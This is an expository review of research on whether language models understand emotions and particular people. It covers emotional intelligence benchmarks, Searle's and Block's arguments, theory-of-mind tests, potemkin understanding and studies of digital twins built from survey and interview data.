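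A short list of options doesn't guarantee a high score, though. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (September 2026) tests models on sentences about two people, one with a positive feeling and one with a negative feeling. The model picks each person's emotion from five options that are all positive or all negative, so it can't rule any out just by knowing whether the feeling is positive or negative. GPT-5.5 did best of seven models, with a macro-F1 of 67.3 out of 100. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, got 66.3, so more than a year of general progress made almost no difference on this test.

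The two human annotators scored 93.0, but the answer key came from their own labels, after someone had settled their disagreements. A person who hadn't labeled the data would probably score lower. FACET's published results compare the models only with each other, so it is unclear whether most people would score higher than 38% on hidden emotions.

Language may account for some of FACET's low scores in English. GPT-5 identified 57.60% of the hidden emotions in Chinese and 31.94% in English, and every other model also did better in Chinese. Lv and colleagues chose the 62 labels partly for their relevance to how people express emotion in Chinese. They checked the English version by translating it back, which can confirm that the words match. But a reply that sounds defiant in a Chinese office may sound merely polite in an English one, which would give an English reader less evidence of the hidden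 emotion.

### Recognising a feeling and responding to it

Lv and colleagues also compared how well the models replied to people in distress. They used a rating system like the one for chess players, in which a model gains points when a judge prefers its reply to another model's. In English, GPT-5 came second of nine on the items with fixed answers and eighth on the replies. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came sixth on the fixed answers and first on the replies. GPT-5 won 1.43% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2, excluding draws.

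One of the Chinese examples shows what the judge rewarded. A woman had cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late and without a present, though days earlier he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. The reply from Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, identified that contrast as what hurt her. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication techniques and a list of solutions.

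The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the nine models tested. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself much, since it placed seventh in English. The researchers picked it partly because it tended to mark down formulaic replies, and they instructed it to penalise long ones. Both choices would lower the score of a model that writes long, structured answers. GPT-5 also came second in English at helping people regulate their emotions, so it was not poor at everything. EQ-Bench, a public leaderboard for emotional intelligence, also uses a model to judge role-plays, so its rankings depend partly on that judge's preferences.

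To choose a judge, Lv and colleagues measured how closely several models agreed with psychologists about which of two replies was better. GPT-5 agreed with the psychologists slightly more than any other candidate did, including Gemini. It could therefore recognise the replies psychologists preferred, even though it didn't write that way by default. Its low rank is evidence about how it behaves, which post-training may largely explain, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 missed what the woman was upset about.

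*Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026) tested expression more directly, using five older models. The source texts were transcripts of short clips from YouTube monologues, such as book and film reviews, which experts had labelled with one of seven emotion categories. Each model rewrote a transcript to remove the emotion, then rewrote it again to put the emotion back. Five people read each result and said which emotion they saw. With GPT-4.1, the strongest of the models, readers saw disappointment in 88% of the texts meant to convey it, but contentment in only 47% of the texts meant to convey contentment.

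The models' scores for expressing emotion correlated fairly strongly, at 0.73 on average, with their scores on three other measures, which covered recognising emotions and being consistent. Those three measures correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.95. With only five models, one or two could account for the difference.

### What does a high score support?

A model might get a high score because the test items were in its training data, since the full item lists of the STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends are online. If this were the main reason for the high scores, models should do worse on tests that are harder to find. But the models averaged 86% on the GECo Regulation items, which are under copyright, and this was their highest score on any of the five tests.

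That comparison needs a correction for guessing, because random choices already earn 50% on GECo Regulation:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (100 − chance)

This gives 72% for GECo Regulation, 71% for the STEM, 73% for the STEU and 81% for GEMOK-Blends. Scores aren't consistently higher on the public tests, which suggests that memorised answers don't fully explain them. This doesn't rule out memorisation, since copyrighted material can also end up in training data. A stronger check is to alter the items and see whether scores fall.

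Models may also do well because they have read about the theories behind the tests. The STEU's answer key comes from a theory about which judgements of a situation produce which emotions, and GECo Management's comes from a theory of workplace conflict. A model that knows these theories knows why an answer counts as correct. This is real knowledge about emotions, and a psychology student might use it in the same way. But where a theory is wrong about people, the model would score points for repeating the mistake.

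Judging by these scores, leading models by early 2025 knew a great deal about which emotions usually follow from which events and which responses psychologists recommend, at least when a short text supplied the relevant facts. The tests came from Australia and Switzerland, and Schlegel and colleagues warn that answers considered correct there may be wrong elsewhere. They also point out that real conversations are often ambiguous and incomplete, and that few studies have examined whether models can use what they learned earlier about a person.

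Jafari and colleagues provide some evidence of how much tidy writing helps models recognise emotions. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.49 on reviewers' own words and 0.74 on its rewritten versions of them. Part of that gap may come from the model reading its own style, but the rewrites were also meant only to convey one emotion, which is rarely people's sole aim when they talk about a book or a film. Many test items resemble the rewrites. In FACET's case, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted most of the pool from which experts selected and revised the items.

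## Do correct answers come from comprehension or imitation?

Suppose a chatbot reads about the funeral and writes that Maria snapped because "at peace" made her mother's last months sound gentle. It may have worked this out from the facts about Maria, or it may have written the kind of sentence that often follows stories about bereaved carers who lose their temper. The answer comes from comprehension if it depends on the facts and how they relate, and from imitation if it depends on how closely the story's wording resembles other texts. Both produce the same answer when Maria is a typical case. A high score on an emotional intelligence test therefore can't show which one produced the answers, because the test items mostly describe typical cases.

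### Two machines that give the right answers

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the book, copies out the characters it prescribes, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. If they sent in Maria's story and asked why she snapped, a sensible answer would come out, but the man wouldn't know that the question was about a funeral. The argument is:

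1. The man does what a computer does when it runs a program, which is to manipulate symbols by rules about their shapes.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but doesn't produce real understanding. If so, the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, is an inadequate test of understanding. His broader conclusion is that human minds are not computer-like systems and must result from biological processes that computers can at best simulate.

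Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the man, the book and the paper together might understand Chinese, just as a Chinese speaker understands it even though none of her brain cells do. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Critics respond that his head might then contain two minds, and that his own failure to understand Chinese would not show that the other mind also fails to understand it.

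Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera, to connect its words to things. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man as more numbers to look up. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running the right program isn't enough, but thought the right connections to the world might supply what was missing.

If the narrow conclusion is right, no language model understands Maria just by running its program, and no test result could change that. But the argument doesn't help predict what a model will get wrong, because the room, which has functional understanding, answers as well as a Chinese speaker does.

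A year later, Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a simpler, imaginary machine. Its programmers write down every possible one-hour typed conversation and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line from it. It could discuss Maria sensibly for an hour, but the programmers would have done all the thinking. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even if only one of them were intelligent.

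Searle argues that running a program is never enough for understanding, while Block's argument excludes only programs that work in the wrong way. On Block's view, a computer might understand Maria, but its answers alone could never prove it, so we would also need to know how it reached them.

A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, testers wouldn't need to look inside it. Another common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Even if only 20 words made sense at each point in a conversation of 1,000 words, there would be 20¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10¹³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model therefore can't work by storing every possible conversation, though this doesn't refute Block, who needs the machine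 to be possible only in principle.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) makes the same point from how developers train models. Training produces an approximation of how language continues in a given context, not a table of canned replies, and most outputs recombine patterns from many sources. A model therefore has to generalise from its training texts to a new story. Researchers can test whether it does this by meaning or by wording, because a model that generalises by meaning should do well on unusual cases, while one that generalises by wording should make mistakes when two texts look alike but mean different things.

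### The false-belief task and its alterations

The question about where Tom will look for his keys was a false-belief task, the best-known kind of theory-of-mind test. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out. A child who says Sally will look in the box is relying on his own knowledge of where the marble is. In another version, Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She hasn't looked inside, and the question is what she thinks it contains.

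*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers came to use such tasks on language models. Michal Kosinski wrote 40 false-belief tasks and suggested from the results that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. Tomer Ullman and others then showed that small changes to the stories could make the models fail. In one changed story, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label shouldn't mislead her, but models still answered that she would expect chocolate. They seemed to have matched the story to a familiar one and given its usual answer.

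In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on five kinds of test. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 had often made the right inference but avoided committing to it. So whether an answer is correct doesn't always show whether the model understood.

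CogToM covers 46 task types, with 8,513 items in Chinese and English. Tong and colleagues gave it to 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025. The researchers posed each four-option item five times, with the options in different orders, so a model couldn't do well by favouring one position. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%.

Most models got between 80% and 95% on items about emotions, desires and non-literal language. On items about what another person can perceive, such as what a scene looks like from their position, the median was only about 20%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. A score that low suggests something in the items draws models to a particular wrong answer. At the funeral, a model might explain convincingly why someone would resent a whispered remark, but fail to account for Maria standing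 too far away to hear it.

Older types of task have also become too easy to distinguish between the best models, which score about 90% to 100% on many items. GPT-5.1's own score may be slightly inflated because it helped write the new items, although people checked and corrected them.

### Answering questions about a mind and adapting to it

In all these tests, someone asks the model about a character's mind. A question such as "What does Sally think is in the box?" implies that Sally's beliefs matter and may differ from the facts. In conversation, nobody gives that hint. If Maria's brother has called an estate agent without telling her, a system that knows about the call has to realise that Maria doesn't before it mentions the agent's valuation to her. Critics therefore argue that answering questions about what someone thinks or feels is a different ability from taking it into account in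 conversation.

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the hint. In one of its 500 stories, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who runs into the trees and stops beside a badly injured person. Mark sees none of this and calls the dog. The model must predict whether Mark will look for Rufus or call an ambulance. People chose correctly 92% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 69% and GPT-5.4 61%. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 90% on an older set of short stories about the location of objects.

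Part of the gap may come from what models learn from fiction. An injured person mentioned in the bushes usually matters later in a story, so a model may be predicting what the author will write next instead of what Mark will do. But people who read fiction were not misled in the same way. A model that treats every character as knowing everything in the text will make the same mistake about Maria and the estate agent.

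*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) has models use what they know about each other in a game. Two copies of a model, each with a profession, see the same four words and must choose the same one without communicating. To succeed, they need to find a Schelling point, a choice that stands out to both players. In an invented example, one player is a baker, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "apple" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "apple", which relates to both. If only the baker knows the other's profession, and the gardener knows that she does, both should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of ovens. If neither knows, the expected answer is "house", which suits anybody.

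Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only leading model in the study, met on the expected word in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models did so in 20% to 30% of games, usually failing because the player who knew more did not account for what the other didn't know. When neither knew, most models failed almost completely unless the prompt told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini had trouble without that prompt. The expected answer in these games is debatable, however, because the baker can see that "oven" and "apple" suit her own trade, but not which of the other two words is meant to be neutral.

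A third study, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), asked models to change what others believe. In this reversal of the Sally-Anne story, the model might have to make Sally believe that an object is in one place when it is in another. It can't talk to her, but it can send people in and out of rooms and move things. It has to let her see the object in its original place, get her out of the room, and then move it. Some tasks required creating a belief about another person's belief, or achieving up to three such goals at once.

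Six models attempted 600 of these tasks, and 40 people each attempted 15 in a click-and-drag version. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to do better than the people, though its results varied more between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) on false-belief tasks were about eight times higher when it answered questions than when it had to act. GPT-5 showed no clear difference. Some models are therefore better at answering than acting, but this isn't a fixed limit on what language models can do.

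### Definitions without use, and words without meaning

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, express this formally. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, a rule that says of every possible example whether it is valid. A keystone is a small set of questions chosen so that, for people:

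all keystone questions answered correctly → the person's interpretation is f*

A model might break this rule by answering every keystone question correctly while its interpretation differs from f*. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after villages said to have been only façades. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

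"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could use concepts they had defined correctly. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed to write an example that met certain conditions 40% of the time, and failed to edit one as instructed 40% of the time. They were also wrong about whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time.

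The results on psychological biases matter most for understanding people. The models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judged whether the writer showed a particular bias, such as assuming the worst possible outcome. Their error rates ranged from 31% to 41%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of these biases, but misjudged 31% of the real posts. However, the correct answer for each post was taken to be the majority view of three psychologists, and experts often disagree about these judgements.

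The researchers also asked models to judge examples the models had just written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, which is hard to explain if it had one stable idea of each concept, even a mistaken one. But o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time, so the problem varied a great deal between models. The study also didn't give people the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood a concept wouldn't make some of the models' errors, but plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a friend's story.

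*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models judge short descriptions of behaviour when a small change in wording changes the meaning. The researchers reworded 30 descriptions from earlier research. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both.

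| | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him: people | −2.94 | 0.48 |
| The same: GPT-4o-mini | −3.90 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners: people | 2.60 | −1.35 |
| The same: GPT-4o-mini | 3.86 | 3.81 |

The models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original items (0.97 to 0.99), but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded items. People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million answers from psychology experiments, changed its ratings by 1.25 points, so the extra training had made it hardly more sensitive to the new meanings.

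Someone who tested these models only on the original items would have concluded that they judged behaviour just as people do. Some of the reworded items are very odd, such as one about stopping a wife from leaving earth, and people disagreed more about them. But the prisoners item is ordinary, and GPT-4o-mini apparently rated a familiar good deed that the reworded text no longer described.

### How much of this survives in newer models?

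The models that failed these tests were mostly small or already old by late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. The versions need the same skill but differ in names, order or appearance, and sometimes in the correct answer. Each model answered every question six times.

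The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four versions. The average for the top five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked twelfth, fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

Some of that fall is expected, because even rare mistakes add up over 16 answers. If a model were right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The leading models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

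When one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family of four versions of a task, it usually made them on only one version and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tended to fail the same version. A model that lacked the skill altogether should fail most versions, so these models seem to have the concept but not apply it when some detail of the question gets in the way.

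Most of the mistakes had nothing to do with people. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, and only three of the 136 families tested implied meaning or sarcasm. But in roughly 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed a crucial detail, or accepted a false premise. These errors resemble the one models made about Sam's transparent bag, but they now made up less than 1% of all answers, even though the researchers had picked questions that earlier models got wrong.

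### What imitation should get wrong

These experiments suggest four criteria for telling whether a system comprehends a situation or just imitates what people write about similar ones. Its answer should change when an important fact changes, however small the difference in wording. Its answer should stay the same when only unimportant details change. It should be able to act on what it can describe. And the internal process behind its answer should use the facts that make the answer right. The fourth criterion is necessary because Block's machine could pass any test of the first three that lasted an hour or less.

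An examiner could test the first criterion on Maria by writing two versions of her story that differ in one sentence. Her mother was frightened and cruel in her last months in one version, and calm and grateful in the other. In both, the friend tells Maria that her mother is at peace now, and Maria snaps. In the first version, the remark may have hurt because it was false. In the second, it was roughly true, so a system needs another explanation, perhaps that nobody had asked about Maria's own rest. If the system gives the same explanation for both, it has probably relied on the general plot.

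The examiner should score answers in pairs and give credit only when both are correct. A system that ignores the altered sentence and gives the same answer twice would score zero, but it would score 50% if each answer were scored separately.

The second criterion is harder to apply to a person's life than to a puzzle. Moving the funeral from Tuesday to Friday, or describing Maria's brother before her mother, shouldn't change anyone's reading of her. But making her a former accountant instead of a former teacher might matter a great deal if she loved her pupils. Before marking a system down for changing its answer, the examiner has to know which details matter to Maria, and only she or people close to her may be able to tell them.

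For the third, a system that says Maria is hiding something behind her jokes should act on that when she jokes with it. It might leave her room to say more instead of joking back or offering five tips for coping with loss. Failure is ambiguous, though, because habits from post-training may keep a system from using what it understands, as may have happened with GPT-5's replies on FACET. To check, the examiner could tell the system to keep its reply short and give no advice, then see whether the reply reflects an understanding of Maria.

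The fourth criterion requires access to the model's activations. Researchers could find the model's representation of the mother's cruelty, suppress it, and see whether the model's explanation of the remark changes. If the explanation stays the same, the model wasn't using that fact, even if it mentioned it. The work on emotion vectors provides a little evidence of this kind, but those experiments used feelings and dangers that were clear from a few sentences, which are much simpler than six years of someone's life.

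A system that met all four criteria across many stories would have a strong claim to functional understanding. Searle could still say it was only a program, and none of these results would prove him wrong.

### People fail these tests too

It would be unfair to demand perfection from AI systems, because people also make mistakes. In a second task by Yang and colleagues, people had to detect whether a character had acted on something he couldn't have known, and they were right only 76% of the time. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the questions selected for Humanity's First Exam, and nobody tested whether they would give the same answers 16 times. When the researchers asked about a treaty from an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real one. People also imitate. A funeral guest who tells a mourner "I know just how you feel" may be repeating a customary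 phrase without having thought about the mourner.

An occasional failure doesn't show that a system comprehends nothing, any more than it does in a person. A system can also use both comprehension and imitation. In the same reply, it might reason carefully about Maria's brother and use a stock phrase about her grief. It makes more sense to ask how often a system relies on imitation, and for which kinds of question, than whether it ever does.

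But Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and models did badly at counting objects in pictures, which most people found easy. Many of these differences have more to do with eyesight than insight, and a being with poor eyesight could still understand Maria well. Still, they mean that people's experience with each other is a poor guide to what a model will get wrong. If Maria's cousin explains perceptively why Maria snapped, we can fairly safely assume the cousin also knows that Maria won't have heard about the estate agent unless someone has told her. We would have to test a model for that separately, even if its explanation were just as perceptive.

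## How well can a model know one particular person?

A model trained on thousands of accounts of bereavement has learned that carers often feel relieved and then guilty about it. It will be right about Maria whenever she is like most carers. Her brother knows that she will agree to the sale at once and call back furious the next day, which no amount of reading about carers in general would reveal. To test whether a model can learn this kind of thing about someone, researchers have to give it information about one real person, ask it a question that the information doesn't directly answer, and check whether it does better than a model that has only information about people in general.

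Researchers test how well a model can know one person by using a digital twin, which is a language model given a real person's data and asked to answer as that person would. The data may be an interview, a set of survey answers or years of social media posts. Researchers usually put the data in the prompt rather than retrain the model. They then ask a new question that the real person has also answered, and compare the two answers. Most of the tests use survey questions because companies sell twins as substitutes for survey respondents and customers.

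### Two large experiments

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer asked each participant for their life story, then about family, work, health, money, politics and religion, adding its own follow-up questions. The interviews lasted about two hours, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, along with a personality questionnaire and economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

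The repeat was needed because people don't always give the same answer twice. On the 150 survey questions used for scoring, participants repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time. It seems unfair to expect a twin to agree with Maria more often than Maria agrees with herself, so the researchers divided one figure by the other:

relative accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ person's own repeat accuracy

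Twins that ran on GPT-4o, and had both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, gave the person's exact answer 68.3% of the time. That is about 86% of the repeat figure of 79.5%, and it is the source of the often-quoted 86%. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues ran the twins again on Claude Opus 5.5, and accuracy rose to 72.8%, or 92% of the repeat figure. Twins that had only the interview reached 88% of the repeat figure.

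The other large experiment, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), relied on questionnaires. The researchers had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions about personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and much else, which took each person about two and a half hours over four sessions. They held back 88 of the questions, mostly classic experiments on judgement and a study of which products people would buy at which prices, and had twins running on GPT-4.1 mini predict the answers. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people repeating their own answers, which gives a relative accuracy of about 87.7%.

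The two sets of figures look alike but measure different things. Park's team counted only exact matches on the survey, whereas Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ largest possible distance)

If Maria answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

### How relative accuracy can mislead

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 80 say yes. When asked again, people give the same answer 82% of the time. A program that always says yes is right 80% of the time, so its relative accuracy is 80 ÷ 82, or 98%, even though it treats everyone alike and is wrong about all 20 people who differ from the majority.

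Relative accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose people have no settled view, and each says yes with a probability of 80% every time somebody asks. They will give the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A program that always says yes will match their answers 80% of the time, so its relative accuracy will be 118% (0.80 / 0.68). A high relative accuracy may therefore mean that a question has a popular answer, or that people answer it carelessly.

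Something similar happens with the real data. Because of the partial credit in Twin-2K-500, random guessing scores 59.2%, which is already 72% of the repeat figure. In the study by Park and colleagues, picking the sample's most common answer to every question scores 59.3%, or about 75% of the repeat figure. It is more informative to start counting from there:

share of the gap closed = (model's accuracy − accuracy of the commonest answer) ÷ (repeat accuracy − accuracy of the commonest answer)

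The table applies this to the twins that ran on Claude Opus 5.5. The last column is simple arithmetic on the published accuracies.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 77% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 88% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
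| The person, two weeks earlier or later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A twin given someone's age, gender, race and politics has a relative accuracy of 77%, which is hardly better than giving everybody the same answer. But the interview closed half the gap. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something about a particular person from what she says about her life.

A further check on 200 of the participants supports this. The researchers compared each twin's answers with the real person's and with those of a generic simulation given no information about that person. The demographic twins agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

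### What the twins got from the interviews

Part of the gain came from answers already in the interviews. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the transcripts and found that a person's interview stated the answer to about 10% of the survey questions and stated or implied the answer to about 41%. One participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years," which settles whether that person has a supervisor at work. Another had stopped trusting banks, which implies an answer to the survey question about confidence in banks. The researchers had already removed 27 survey questions that closely duplicated interview questions, but people can also reveal an answer while talking about something else.

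Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, raise the objection that the interview and the survey cover many of the same parts of life, so some of the twins' success may show only that the answers were already in the data. That is fair, although friends also know things about Maria because she has told them. On questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview twins still did about 5 points better than the demographic ones. So the interviews helped beyond supplying the answers, but this advantage was much smaller than the headline figure.

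The economic games were a harder test because participants had to act instead of describing themselves. They decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger, and no transcript stated what they would do. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given the interview and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The two-hour life-story interviews therefore didn't help predict what people did with the money.

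Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. The team has not released the interviews, so other groups can't use them to rebuild the twins. This makes the findings of independent studies with other data important.

### Right on average, wrong about the person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of the people in Twin-2K-500. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share an article or apply for a job, and how they felt about hiring algorithms. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to the original 500 questions. On 105 of the 164 outcomes (64%), the twins' average answer differed significantly from the people's.

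The researchers also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which measures whether the people who scored high had twins who scored high.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Models given 500 facts about a person were no more accurate than models given 14, and hardly more accurate than models given none. The correlation improved to 0.197, but that means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the differences between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04).

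An example from Peng and colleagues shows how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have on a seven-point scale, and one answers 2 and the other 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, so each is off by one. Twins with the full data might answer 3 and 5. Each is still off by one, so accuracy is unchanged, but they now correctly indicate which person feels less in control. On the actual question about lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 with the full data, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

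Correlations also need care, because there are two ways to calculate them. Peng's team compared different people on the same question. For personality, Park's team compared different traits within the same person, and found a correlation of 0.73 for twins given only demographic information. But most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin that predicts the same typical profile for everyone will correlate well with nearly everyone. The demographic twins' average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, no smaller than the error from predicting the sample average for every participant. With the interview and survey answers, the error fell to 0.47.

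The twins' answers in Peng's studies also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to that of a model with no information about the person (a gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own answer (0.252). Newer models available at the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) found the same tendency in people's personality scores. The researchers gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. The models did not consistently predict better with the posts than without them, and longer extracts did not reliably help. They did best with people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores,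 their predictions often stayed near the middle, or were good at one end of the scale and bad at the other. Since most people are near the middle, a model can have a low average error just by predicting scores that are typical of the population.

Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could turn these scores into consistent answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. For that model, at least, acting out a known personality was easier than inferring one from someone's writing. All four models were old by the time the study appeared, and stronger ones might infer more from the posts.

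The twins also make more sensible choices than the people they model. In one of the held-back questions in Twin-2K-500, participants imagined a flu that kills 10% of those it affects and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. On a guessing task, every twin chose the best strategy, but only about 30% of people did. If Maria turned down a very good offer for the house, a twin like these would probably have predicted that she would accept.

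Digital twins can match a group's average without capturing how its members differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose a set of twins reproduces the average result of an experiment exactly, and their answers are then shuffled so that each person gets somebody else's. The average stays the same, but the answers no longer contain any information about who said what. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data, they found that twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some results, but did not reliably make the twins better at showing who differed.

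### When personal history helps

The most favourable independent result comes from a German study, *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which built twins of 500 people from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation, calculated across people as in Peng's studies, was 0.59, which would account for about 35% of the differences between people. More history improved the twins, but the gains shrank once they had about three quarters of the available information.

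One likely reason these twins did so much better than Peng's is that they were asked different kinds of questions. A household survey covers work, family and money, and answers about one help predict answers about the others. Someone who knows that Maria gave up teaching to nurse her mother can guess a good deal about her income and how she spent her days. Peng's team deliberately asked about new and varied things, many of which had no obvious connection with the information the twins already had.

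A Dutch study supports this explanation. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models people's survey answers from before 2023 and had them predict the same people's later answers. In the larger of the two tasks, GPT-5.4 predicted the exact answer 47.8% of the time with no information about the person, 50.7% with background facts such as age and household, and 53.1% when it also had a profile of the person and the most relevant earlier answers. The models' predictions were closest on family, politics and religion, and less accurate on personality, leisure and social life. They were also less accurate in the cases where knowing someone personally matters most, namely subjective questions, questions that divide people, and people whose pattern of answers was rare.

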